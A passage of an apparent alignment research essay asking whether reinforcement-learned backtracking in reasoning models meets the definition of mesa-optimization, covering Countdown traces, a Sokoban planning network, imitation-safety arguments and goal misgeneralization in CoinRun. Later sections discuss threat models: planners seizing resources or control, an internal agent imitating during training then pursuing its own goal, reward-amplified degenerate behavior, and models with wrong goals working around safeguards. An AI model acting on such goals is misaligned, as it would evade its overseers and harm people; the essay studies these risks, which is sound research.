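On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three. But it also more often left the correct move outside the top three and strengthened a wrong top-ranked move. These opposite effects help explain the pass@k dispute. As training went on, pass@1 kept rising, while pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models.

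Amplification can easily find a single move with a probability below 5%, since even a 4% move turns up in about half of all groups of 16 samples. Samples are much less likely to solve a puzzle that needs several such moves in a row, because the small probabilities multiply. The same applies to a solution that needs several well-placed backtracks.

The results of reinforcement learning still depend on the base model. Models with a lower pretraining loss did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and those pretrained on more data improved faster.

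### New procedures or a new way of searching

Amplification alone doesn't explain the results for the rewriting language and the Boolean circuits, where training produced procedures that the starting model didn't have in any practical sense. The new procedures compressed old ones, so the model could do in one step what used to take two or more. With a higher token limit, the old steps could in principle have solved the same problems.

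Experiments in other areas found a similar limit in 2025. *RL Grokking Recipe* trained models to write programs that simulate moving objects. On combinations of features that the models hadn't seen, such as boxes that both rotate and move, the share of fully correct programs rose from near zero to 60–70%. It stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as finding perfectly periodic motion. *OMEGA* also reports near-zero accuracy on most of its math tests that required a new strategy.

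Fine-tuning had already taught the chess models to search in their traces. Reinforcement learning made the search broader and improved the candidate moves, but the maximum depth hardly changed, and the models still had trouble with continuations of more than five moves.

Showing that reinforcement learning created a new general habit of search would require stronger evidence. Such evidence could come from a base model that never returns to an earlier point after a failed attempt, even across as many samples as the whole training run draws, and whose training data contains no traces that do so. After reinforcement learning on Countdown alone, the model would track which branches had failed and choose the next one accordingly. It would do the same in Sudoku and in proofs, where it was never rewarded, and changing the outcome of a branch would change what it tried next. None of the experiments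 above meets that description. Yuan and colleagues' transfer from strings to Countdown comes closest, but the string problems taught the model to carry out a given sequence of operations, not to look for one.

Short runs may understate what reinforcement learning can build. In the rewriting language, a comparison at iteration 4,000 would have missed the rise of macros. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* resumed training after progress seemed to have stopped, and 2,000 further steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. Model size may also matter. The comparisons in this dispute used models of at most 32 billion parameters, far smaller than R1-Zero, so they do not show what happens in the largest runs. Repeating the test at that scale would require the original base model, checkpoints from throughout the run, and enough knowledge of the mid-training data to rule out that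 the procedure appeared there.

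## Whether search in a reasoning trace meets the definition of learned optimization

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Training is an optimizer because it searches through possible settings of a network's weights. If the trained network is also an optimizer, the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer. The definition has five conditions.

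1. There is a space of options.
2. The system searches that space.
3. It scores options against an objective and favors those that score high.
4. It explicitly represents that objective.
5. The search happens inside the system.

The definition concerns the computation a system carries out, not the results it achieves. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but the cap's designer, not the cap, searched for a way to do that. Hubinger defended this focus on internal structure in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). He argued that a model that searches for ways to reach a goal and a model that follows a set of heuristics can behave identically throughout training, but may behave very differently in a new situation. He also argued that once a model selects from a large set of options by some criterion, that criterion has in effect become an objective, so it matters what the criterion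 is.

Hubinger and colleagues concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition. Some cases are therefore borderline however much we learn about the model, and search in a reasoning trace may be one of them.

### A Countdown trace, line by line

The trace below is an invented attempt at the earlier Countdown puzzle, with the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32. It resembles what models trained on the game write.

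| Line | Text | Condition it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I need to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4." | States the objective (4) |
| 2 | "30 + 25 − 3 − 4 = 48, which is not 32." | Tries an option (1, 2) and compares it with the target (3) |
| 3 | "Too high, so subtract the 25. (30 − 25) × 4 + 3 = 23, which is too low." | Uses the failure to choose another option (2) and scores it (3) |
| 4 | "Go back to 30 − 25 = 5 and add the 3 first. (5 + 3) × 4 = 32." | Returns to an earlier point and tries again (2, 3) |
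| 5 | "Check: 30 − 25 + 3 = 8, 8 × 4 = 32, and each number appears once." | Scores the solution again, now against both rules (3) |

The trace appears to meet the first three conditions. Whether it meets the second and third depends on whether the checks affect what the model writes next. If the model would have written line 4 even if line 3 had come out at 32, the text only describes a search. The text can't establish that the fifth condition holds, because it doesn't determine what counts as "inside".

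Now suppose the model answers "(30 − 25 + 3) × 4" at once. The answer is just as good, but the text contains no search. The model may have learned that a small difference times 4 often works, or it may have compared several options in its activations before writing the first character. The definition would classify these cases differently, even though the output is the same.

In a third arrangement, an ordinary program asks the model for 1,000 answers, calculates each one and keeps any that equals 32. The program and model together perform a search, but a programmer wrote the search and chose the objective, and the model only supplies candidates. Hubinger and colleagues treat such hard-coded search as an alternative to learned optimization, and suggest that building it in might make training less likely to produce a network that searches by itself.

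Developers of AI agents have begun to make the same distinction for practical reasons. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes earlier systems for improving prompts and programs in which an external controller "owns the search policy" and the language model makes only local edits. It then asks whether a model with suitable tools can run the whole search through its own reasoning. In the Countdown trace, the model likewise controls what it tries next and when it stops.

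### Whether written text is internal

A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much search it can do before writing the next token. Each token it writes then becomes input for later tokens. In the trace above, the result "23, which is too low" reaches line 4 at least partly through the text.

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay written at the AI company Conjecture, therefore distinguishes a mesa-optimizer that could form within a single forward pass (one trip through the layers) from one that could form across many linked passes, with earlier passes leaving information in the text for later ones. The essay considers a powerful optimizer of the first kind hard to build in current architectures, which can't loop or branch as a tree search does. It expects the second kind to be difficult in ordinary text generation too. But a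 reasoning trace is a kind of scratchpad, and the essay notes that the whole purpose of a scratchpad is to pass information forward.

The Countdown search is mostly external if "the system" means the network during one forward pass, but internal if it means the network together with the text it has written so far. The second reading seems to fit the definition's purpose better, which is to find out whether training produced whatever does the selecting. The model writes every line of the trace itself, like a person doing long division on paper, and no outside program picks among the attempts.

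Hubinger and colleagues expect memory to make mesa-optimization more likely, because a system that can store intermediate results has more time to finish a complicated search. Their simplest example is a recurrent network, which passes its activations from one step to the next. They don't discuss reasoning traces, but a trace similarly carries intermediate results forward, as text. People can read the trace, edit it or cut it short, which matters a great deal for oversight but doesn't seem relevant to whether a search is taking place.

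A stricter reader could object that the word "internally" then excludes very little. This objection is fair for agents that keep notes in files or call other programs, because it is hard to say where those systems end. The boundary is much easier to identify when one model writes and rereads a trace on its own.

### Whether a target in the prompt is a represented objective

The user's prompt supplies the number 32, but that number serves as an objective only if the model compares its results with it, continues after a mismatch and stops after a match. The model brings these dispositions to every puzzle.

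Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier on their Countdown model's activations just before the model labeled an attempt as right or wrong. After the first few layers, the classifier's accuracy was usually above 90%. Adding the classifier's direction to the activations could make the model report a solution it hadn't found or reject one it had. So the model represents whether an attempt meets the target, and its label depends on that representation.

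"Score high" suggests a scale, and this yes-or-no test can serve as one with two values. Many standard search programs use such a test. The "too high" and "too low" in the invented trace also indicate which way to go.

A route planner takes its destination from the user, and most people would still say that it optimizes. Similarly, a target in the prompt can count as represented while the model works on the problem. If the target were 33 instead of 32, the model could run the same search for 33. It doesn't follow that the model has a lasting goal of reaching 32, or any lasting goal. Any goal that persists across prompts must be more general, perhaps finding what the prompt asks for or producing an answer that a grader would accept, and we can't tell which from the Countdown trace.

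Hubinger and colleagues make a related distinction between two ways that information about the training objective can enter a model. Training may build it into the model's own objective. The information can also come through the model's input, and the model may then know about the training objective without adopting it. They consider this second route potentially less stable. A Countdown prompt is a mild version of the second route, because the specific target comes from the input while the habit of pursuing it comes from training.

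Countdown also fits the fourth condition unusually well, because the prompt contains the number that defines success. A model checking a proof has no such number and has to rely on a standard of valid reasoning that is spread through its weights. Calling that standard "explicitly represented" requires a more charitable reading of the term.

### Whether a few attempts count as search

The definition sets no minimum number of options. Still, three attempts seem few compared with the millions of positions a chess program examines, and simple arithmetic shows that they contribute little here.

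The four numbers can be put in 24 orders, with 5 ways to place the brackets and 64 choices of three operations, so there are 7,680 expressions that use all four. Only 16 equal 32, and all 16 are rearrangements of the same solution. Someone picking expressions at random would need 480 tries on average. Hubinger and colleagues suggest measuring optimization by the number of times a search cuts the space of options in half. By that measure, finding a solution takes log2(480), or about 8.9 halvings. Picking the best of three random candidates achieves only about log2(3), or 1.6 halvings.

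The other seven or so must come from the choice of candidates. The model has learned which combinations are promising, and its second and third attempts may also make use of how the earlier ones failed. A trace in which the third attempt succeeds is therefore a little search added to a lot of learned judgment. (A longer trace can shift the balance, although slowly, since each further halving takes twice as many random candidates.)

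The attempts may also depend on one another less than they seem to. In a sample trace from Lee and colleagues' model, with the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, the model works through four sums and differences in a regular order and then tries 40 × 14 / 20, which works. After each failure it tries again, but the failure doesn't visibly affect what it tries next. Programmers call this "generate and test", and it is about the simplest procedure that counts as search.

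Language models also tend to search narrowly when researchers use them as optimizers. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) had three models look for the lowest point of unknown functions by proposing one point at a time, and compared them with standard methods. The models searched greedily, which worked well on functions with many low points, where nearly any descent ends at an acceptable one. They did worse than CMA-ES, an established evolutionary algorithm, on physical tasks whose best solution was isolated. Their reasoning traces described something like following a slope, and their proposals covered little of the space.

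Greedy search fits the definition, even though it is a poor form of search. Gradient descent also moves step by step from its current point, and Hubinger and colleagues count it as an optimizer. So a handful of attempts can qualify, provided that their results affect what happens next. Search can meet the definition and still contribute little, as is often the case in short traces.

### Narrower and wider uses of the term

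The mixture of judgment and search has a name in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A direct optimizer works out an answer afresh for each problem x by comparing possible answers y under a score R:

y* = argmax over y of R(x, y)

An amortized optimizer does its optimization beforehand. Training adjusts the parameters φ of a function f so that f(x) is close to good answers across many solved examples, and a new problem then needs only one evaluation of f. The optimizer is called amortized because the computation used to find solutions is spread over all later uses.

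A model that immediately writes (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 is amortizing, unless it searches in its activations. The longer trace combines amortized and direct optimization, since the model uses amortized judgment to propose attempts and direct comparison to choose among them. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, divides the work the same way, with a network that suggests moves and a tree search that examines them, but people programmed its search. The essay describes prompting a model to reason step by step as drawing out "a very basic direct optimization or planning capability". In its terms, mesa-optimization occurs when training an amortized optimizer produces a direct one.

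The distinction between direct and amortized optimization matters because they scale differently. With enough time, a direct optimizer can find answers unlike anything in its training data. An amortized optimizer depends on how well its training generalizes, so its behavior should stay closer to that data. Longer traces should therefore help on unfamiliar problems if the model uses them to compare candidate solutions, but not much if it merely repeats familiar ones.

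Some people find the 2019 definition too strict to be useful. *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* objects that it excludes humans, who are supposed to be the standard example. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and they pursue other things, but they mostly act without an explicit objective or a deliberate comparison of options. The post also describes a simple network that has learned to walk to the nearest key in a maze. This network could competently pursue the wrong goal without searching over options.

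One answer is that people do sometimes meet the definition, for example when they write down their options, estimate the cost of each and choose the cheapest. This doesn't cover most human behavior, but it fits reasoning traces fairly well. A model that writes out attempts and compares each with a stated target is doing in text what critics of the definition say people seldom do in their heads.

Other alignment researchers treat optimization as a matter of degree. They expect networks to contain a jumble of heuristics with some elements of search, much like a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who barely calculates and relies on patterns learned through years of slower calculation. On this view, a model does not become an optimizer at any particular moment, and how far ahead it can plan matters more than whether it "really" is one.

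*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a recent teaching text, applies the term broadly, to any trained model that searches for a good answer, for example by planning, instead of memorizing one for each situation. It says this can happen in training on next-word prediction as well as in reinforcement learning, and it does not require an explicitly represented objective. Some commentators go further and include every large language model since GPT-3, arguing that these models can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. As others have replied, this is a weak sense of the word. It would also make the base model a mesa-optimizer before it was trained to reason, so the label could not help determine what reinforcement learning adds.

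### A network that plans without writing

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. It is a useful comparison because researchers have found planning inside a network that plays it, with no text involved. The network has 1.28 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as the smallest GPT-2. It learned by reinforcement learning, earning 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box pushed onto a target, and losing 0.1 for every step.

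Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found activations that predicted the network's actions about 50 steps ahead, and changing those activations changed its actions. The network also sometimes moved in circles at the start of a level. Because it is recurrent, each of these extra steps gives it more computation before it commits to a plan. Training encouraged this behavior even though each step lowers its score.

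The follow-up study *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) worked out much of the method. It reports that the network builds its plan using a map of the level for each direction of movement, where high activation on a square means the box should be pushed in that direction from there.

1. It marks short path segments next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends them square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
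3. When a segment runs into a wall, negative activation spreads back along it and erases the last few moves, so that another route can develop.
4. Where two routes compete, the one with stronger activation suppresses the other.

The third step is a form of backtracking. To confirm that these maps hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing 37 other channels reduced it by only 10.5%. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues also report in their talk slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, that the network ignored the wall when they removed the negative activations. This is the kind of evidence a functional check requires, because changing the check's result changes the plan.

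Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers that act toward goals exist, and that the model they studied is one. They leave open whether modern AI agents, which "appear to reason", internally optimize a goal.

The network clearly meets the conditions on options, search and location, but it meets the condition on an objective less clearly. The strength of activation along a path works somewhat like a score, but it doesn't include the penalty for each step. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes only because the shorter one connects to the target first, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer route. So part of the network's apparent objective is a by-product of how it searches and isn't represented anywhere.

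Unlike the Sokoban network, the Countdown trace has an objective written out in numbers, but whether its search is internal is debatable. If we read the definition of learned optimization strictly enough to exclude the trace because its text isn't internal, and the Sokoban network because its scoring is partly implicit, hardly any learned system will meet it.

### Which conditions amplified backtracking meets

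A model that backtracks has a space of options, since it must at least choose between continuing and trying something else. It meets this condition however often it backtracks, and whether or not it copied the behavior from human text.

A reasoning trace meets the search and scoring conditions only if its checks can affect the answer. If reinforcement learning only made a model write ten times as many checks that never affect the answer, it would not produce any optimization. But if a check determines whether the model stops or tries again, even a single backtrack meets both conditions. A base model that occasionally does this is already a weak optimizer when it does so.

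Amplification can make traces that contain search more common, which changes how often the model optimizes but not how well. More significantly, it can lengthen the search within a trace, so that the model relies more on comparing options and less on learned judgment.

Whether the requirements of explicit representation and internal location are met remains disputed. Further experiments won't fully settle this, because people disagree about what "explicit" and "internal" should cover. Countdown seems to meet both requirements on a reasonable reading. For proofs, researchers would first have to find the standard the model uses to judge its own attempts.

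Two traces from the same model can also differ in whether they meet the definition, as when R1 recalls one answer immediately but has to work toward another. It makes more sense to ask whether a model is optimizing on a particular problem than whether it is an optimizer in general.

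## Whether it matters that the routines were copied from people

The definition of learned optimization concerns what a model computes, not where the model got the procedure. Even so, it can seem odd to call a model an optimizer when it learned to backtrack from text in which people backtrack. The doubt can take the form of an argument:

1. The routines come from human text.
2. The model reproduces them because they are likely text, not because they serve an objective of its own.
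3. Learned optimization requires routines that serve an objective of the model's own.

If the argument is sound, copied routines are not learned optimization, and a model doesn't become an optimizer by using them more often.

### What a model has to learn before it can copy

The routines in recent base models may not come entirely from human text, since mid-training often adds reasoning traces that other models wrote. A more basic problem is that human text leaves out the mental steps people don't write down. Someone solving a Countdown puzzle may write "48, which is not 32" without writing how they compared the numbers. To predict "not" in the right places, the network has to learn its own way of comparing numbers during training.

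Predicting a text can be harder than writing it. An author with a calculator can fill a table with products of seven-digit numbers, but a model that predicts the table has to produce the digits without a calculator. So a model may have copied the sequence of moves (try something, compare, go back) from people, even though it did not copy the computation behind each move.

### Text can be likely and still do something

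A model could write "wait, let me check" as often as people do, but equally often after correct and incorrect steps, and then carry on regardless of the result. The argument holds for such a model, because its checks don't affect what it does next and so aren't part of any search.

But this model is also a poor imitator. Suppose 5% of the steps in human solutions contain an error, and people write "wait" after 40% of errors and 1% of correct steps, or 2.95% of all steps. A model that gives the word a 2.95% chance after every step matches the overall human rate, and its average prediction loss is 0.133 nats per step (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). A model that recognizes errors and matches both rates has a loss of 0.087 nats, about a third lower. Next-token training therefore favors detecting errors, because errors help predict what people write next. This may partly explain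 why the Olmo 3 base model already wrote "wait" more often after errors than after correct steps.

The same applies to the text after the "wait". If people who stop to check usually find the mistake, the most likely continuation is one where the model finds it too. Likelihood explains why the model has the routine, but the routine may still work by comparing results with a target and going back when they don't match.

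A student who learns long division is in a similar position. To divide 952 by 28, the student tries 4 as the first digit of the answer, multiplies 28 by 4 to get 112, sees that this is more than 95 and goes back to 3. The student copied every move from a teacher and may care only about finishing the homework. Yet the student does search for the digit that fits, and the result of each multiplication determines whether the student goes back.

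"An objective of its own" can therefore mean either the objective within a procedure, such as finding the largest digit that fits in long division, or a reason for carrying out the procedure, such as the student's wish to please the teacher. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires only that the system represent the objective its search uses, and a copied routine can meet that requirement. The argument could be saved by requiring that the model search in service of a further goal, but that would replace learned optimization with a narrower concept. Such a goal still matters for safety, because it could persist from one problem to the next.

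### Two networks with the same weights

The claim that a model reproduces routines "because they are likely text" might instead be about how the model learned them. If one network learned its routines by imitation and another by reward, but both ended up with identical weights, they would assign the same probability to every continuation of every prompt. Their activations would also be the same, so either both networks are optimizers or neither is.

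This is less far-fetched than it sounds. Take a simple version of outcome reinforcement learning that doesn't subtract the group average from the rewards. If 4 of 16 sampled solutions are correct, the update is

Σ rᵢ ∇ log p(yᵢ | x) = Σ over the 4 correct solutions of ∇ log p(yᵢ | x)

Here ∇ log p(y | x) is the direction in which to change the weights to make solution y more probable. The wrong solutions drop out because their reward is zero, and what remains is the update for supervised fine-tuning on the four correct solutions. Researchers could save the correct solutions from an entire run and fine-tune a second copy of the starting model on them, in the same order and with matching settings. The second copy would take the same steps and end with the same weights, although it only ever imitated. (The equivalence isn't exact for GRPO, which also makes wrong solutions less probable.)

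We therefore can't tell from a model's training history alone whether it is an optimizer. The history is still useful evidence when nobody can read the model's objectives from its weights, because different kinds of training usually produce different networks. It has to include the source of any text the model imitated, since the second copy in the example learned from text that had already been filtered by a test of correctness.

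A model that learns its routines from R1's traces reproduces them because they are likely text, but they became likely in R1 partly because they led to correct answers. The model may pick up only R1's phrasing, or a search procedure shaped by reward. Either way, it didn't copy the routines directly from people, so an argument that relies on their human origin doesn't apply.

### Optimizing by imitation, or imitating by optimization

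In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano responded to Eliezer Yudkowsky's pessimism about AI. Yudkowsky doubted that developers could train powerful systems by having them imitate human thought, because too much of that thought can't be observed. Christiano found this plausible, but put the chance that imitation would be economically competitive when transformative AI arrives closer to 50-50. He also noted that many techniques lie between copying individual reasoning steps and optimizing end to end for outcomes. Today's reasoning models combine imitation with optimization for outcomes.

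One commenter on the post agreed that imitation could produce powerful systems, but predicted that in the limit it would produce "a powerful mesa-optimizer that figures out how to imitate them". A reply distinguished two arrangements.

- Imitation comes first: the system optimizes because it imitates people who optimize.
- Optimization comes first: the system imitates because its search is aimed at accurate imitation.

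Suppose a model must continue a forum post in which a beginner attempts a Countdown puzzle with a target of 32. If imitation comes first, the model runs something like the beginner's search for 32. If optimization comes first, the model searches for the text a beginner would most probably write, and reaching 32 matters only if the beginner would reach it. The two models might write the same post.

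According to the reply, imitation appeared to come before optimization in existing language models, because it is much easier to get them to optimize by having them imitate a person solving a problem than by making them solve a hard problem to predict what a person will do. However, according to the same discussion, most real systems will be messier than either arrangement, and settling the matter requires evidence.

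Another participant found the distinction confusing and objected, "If you're imitating an optimizer, you're still an optimizer." This is correct about the definition, at least when the imitation reproduces the search and not just its wording, as the long-division student's does. The distinction is still useful because the two arrangements have different objectives. A search for 32 ends with the puzzle, but a search for accurate predictions would have the same objective on every prompt, which makes that objective a candidate for a lasting goal. Another suggestion was to drop the labels and compare systems directly by how they generalize and how simple their goals are, which seems better suited to experiments.

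The order could also change as models improve. One argument in the thread is that a faithful model of a human brain takes a very long description, so training that favors simple solutions may instead produce a shorter program that works out what people will do. For example, a model might learn several human reasoning strategies and search for the one that best predicts the present writer. One objection is that such programs are slow to run, and a network has limited computation. Others replied that ordinary training penalizes complexity more than slowness, provided the program fits in the network. Christiano's post lends some support to the worry about a change of order, because he agrees with Yudkowsky that an AI trained on examples of someone trying to be nice would be more likely to eventually imitate the physical process that produced the examples than to absorb a general habit of niceness.

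### What changes when reward replaces likelihood

During next-token training, the model's predictions never affect the text that follows. If the model predicts "wait" where the author continued without it, training corrects that prediction, and the next one is still based on the author's text. In outcome reinforcement learning, the model's own "wait" becomes part of the trace and can affect everything after it. Training can then strengthen a routine because it leads to rewarded outcomes, whether or not people often write that way.

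When training includes a KL penalty, the optimal distribution derived by Korbak and colleagues makes a trace's probability depend on both how likely the base model was to write it and whether its answer is correct. A routine can therefore persist because the base model already used it, because it helps, or because it happens to appear in traces with correct answers. Familiarity alone may not be enough to preserve a routine. When Kou and colleagues taught a small model to begin sentences with "Wait," the habit disappeared under GRPO while accuracy rose.

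After reinforcement learning, it is no longer accurate to explain the surviving routines only as likely text, but it would be just as wrong to conclude that the model now wants reward. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that training an AI to maximize a reward doesn't generically make it "motivated" to do so, and that at some level of capability many different motivations would produce the same behavior in training. A student whose teacher praises correct answers may come to care about praise, mathematics or getting home early, and will check the division in each case.

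Reward can also amplify behavior that people wouldn't show. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) had the base model of Mixtral-8x7B write both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. They trained the teacher with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when a classifier rated the student's replies as positive. A strict limit on the total KL divergence kept the teacher close to the base model.

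With a KL limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and scored 0.5, and the teacher's empty messages left room for many such replies in a 256-token conversation. Most of the KL divergence came at the start. After a few empty turns, the base model also assigned high probability to more of them, so continuing added almost no divergence. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the untrained teacher 88.7% of the time. In longer conversations under the same limit, the share of empty turns rose further.

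The teacher was still silent much of the time with a limit of 10 nats, which corresponds roughly to a behavior that the base model shows once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" in even one of 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the trained teacher was closer to the base model's imitation of people than to how people actually behave.

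They explain this with a theorem about an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives shorter programs more weight. Any program that predicts human behavior can be extended with a clause that switches it to maximizing reward after some event that has never happened before. If the clause takes 20 extra bits, the new program starts with about a millionth of the original's weight. The data can't lower that ratio, because the two programs have made identical predictions so far. An agent trained on reward can then switch to the reward-maximizing behavior after the event while diverging from the imitator by about 14 nats in total, however long the behavior continues. More human data helps very little, since simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

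The experiment supports only part of this account, because Mixtral isn't an ideal imitator, staying silent isn't a search, and a classifier for positive remarks is easier to satisfy than a check on a mathematical answer. The experiment does show that a behavior can be amplified from a model of human text without being typical of humans. Cohen and colleagues recommend counting total divergence instead of divergence per token. This matters for long reasoning traces, where an average divergence of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over 20,000 tokens.

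### Whether imitating people is safe

If a model's routines are human ones, it might seem safer than a model that invented its own. *When can a mimic surprise you?* notes that a number of AI safety researchers consider models that imitate safer than reinforcement learners, often because they seem less driven by goals. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argued that imitating people could itself be dangerous:

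1. People plan, so a flexible model that learns to imitate their decisions should learn something close to their planning process.
2. It won't learn exactly the right process.
3. It might therefore learn a planning process whose goals conflict with ours.

Krueger's example is a person who plans only a limited number of steps ahead, or who is satisfied with a limited amount of what they want. A model imitating this person might learn the planning without the limit. A planner without limits is arguably simpler to describe, and it has reasons to acquire resources and avoid interference whatever its goal. This would be learned optimization from imitation alone. Krueger was unsure how much the problem matters, and suggested that small mistakes in imitation might be harmless or that developers could choose models less prone to planning.

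The main objection is that the training data are evidence against the model being an unlimited planner. Cohen and Hutter (2025) point out in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that no person has ever pursued a goal by first taking over the world to guarantee success. Even extreme human effort, such as agonizing for hours over the wording of a paper, looks nothing like that. A model could behave like a person in most situations and like an unlimited planner in a few, but this is a more complicated explanation of the data than one in which the planning is always human-like.

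Krueger had called an earlier version of this objection a very good argument, but imagined that a neural network might first learn to plan in general and only later learn the limits and shortcuts that people use. The network could be dangerous in between. That is possible, but only if the network became capable of causing harm before it learned how people stop. Human text contains many examples of people stopping, including on problems they haven't solved.

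Cohen and Hutter also make a positive case. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had that control. A model that took control and accepted extinction would be a terrible imitation of a person, and training pushes an imitator to become indistinguishable from a person. They then reply to six arguments for the opposite conclusion, including three that bear on copied routines.

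Yudkowsky has argued that a system able to simulate a person's means-end reasoning must contain the ability to reason that way. Cohen and Hutter accept that but deny that it is dangerous. A planning routine takes a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects, and returns a plan. An imitator runs the routine with a particular person's goal to work out what that person would write, so the plan is used as a prediction and is not carried out. When developers connect a model to email or a command line, however, some of the plans it writes are carried out, and Cohen and Hutter's reply then depends on those plans being as modest as human ones.

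Another of Yudkowsky's arguments resembles the case in which optimization comes first. Predicting accurately may require deciding what to attend to, and an internal agent that makes those decisions might seize resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter answer that such an agent would only need to understand how its choices affect the computation that produces the prediction. Its choices would never have had a visible effect on the outside world, so it would have no reason to adopt the more complicated belief that they could.

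They give a related answer to the worry that an internal agent might imitate people during training only to pursue its own goal later. During training, such an agent's only useful function would be to approve the output of the part of the network that imitates people. A fixed "yes" could do this equally well, so training should gradually remove the agent. They consider this a reason for serious doubt but not a conclusive argument, partly because it depends on the network's architecture.

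Matthew Barnett, who agrees with the positive case's conclusion, raised the best objection to it in an April 2024 comment on the paper. Barnett wrote that no human has taken total control because none has been able to, so history has no data on whether anyone would choose to. A commenter replied that few people would want to acquire $10 trillion without broad consent. Barnett would be surprised if fewer than 10% wanted to, assuming they could get the money and keep it. Barnett still expects imitators to be safe, because imitation probably won't make them powerful enough to take control, but warns against relying on that weakness in the long run.

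Cohen and Hutter could answer that an imitator copies human limits along with human motives, so a model that succeeded where every person has failed would still be a bad imitation. That answer works for a model trained only to imitate people, but it is much weaker for one that starts with human routines and is then rewarded for solving problems people can't, because rewarding solutions does nothing to preserve human limits. Cohen and Hutter exclude long-term planners trained "to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". Reasoning models fall between pure imitators and these planners, and their human starting point becomes less reassuring the further reward moves them from it.

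## Whether amplification changes the risk of goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization can occur even in a reasoning model that learned its habits from human text. The model competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The best known uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The agent still dodged enemies, so its skills had carried over to the new levels, but the goal it had learned was closer to "move right" than to "get the coin".

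The reward was correct, since only the coin ever earned points. In reward misspecification, by contrast, the reward is flawed, and a model scores well by doing something unwanted. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both problems can happen together, when developers train on an imperfect reward and the model then generalizes badly. Reasoning models are exposed to this combination because the automatic graders used to train them are imperfect.

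Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and an easier goal must coincide with the intended one during training but not afterward. Small changes in the training data can then decide which goal the agent learns. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a maze game, however, the agent kept heading for the upper right corner until its target had appeared across quite a large area. An ambiguous reward does not always lead to the wrong goal. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that learned to pursue the coin after further practice on levels with moved coins, without any reward information on those levels.

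### Why the definition doesn't require search

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define the problem by behavior. A model misgeneralizes its goal when, in a new situation, it keeps the abilities that the intended goal requires but acts in a way that fits a different goal. The model need not represent that other goal internally. One of their agents had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is only a loss of ability. When they replaced the expert with a guide that took the wrong order, the agent followed the guide skillfully and collected repeated penalties, doing worse than if it had stood still.

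The CoinRun agent is a plain feedforward network, and Langosco and colleagues state that goal misgeneralization can occur without learned optimization. So whether a reasoning trace counts as learned optimization doesn't settle how risky the model is. Search can make a wrong goal more damaging, though. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that predicts the effects of its actions and rates the predicted outcomes. If the ratings are biased, better predictions only help the agent pursue the wrong goal more competently.

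Because the definition is based only on behavior, it can include what most people would call a bad habit. A stricter test is whether the model finds another way to reach the same goal when the old way stops working. The CoinRun agent passes this test only in part. It got past obstacles it had never seen, but when Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, it ran straight through in all 114 cases, so it wasn't aiming for any particular place. The stricter test matters for reasoning models because a habit usually does limited damage, whereas a model with a wrong goal will work around obstacles, including safeguards.

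### Three places for a wrong goal in a routine

A checking or backtracking routine can encode a wrong goal in what it tests for, when it starts, or when it stops.

CoinRun provides an example of a check that tests for the wrong thing. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with PPO, which uses a second network, the critic, as a kind of check on the agent's progress. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. A reasoning model's check could go wrong in the same way if it tested whether a proof looks like a finished proof.

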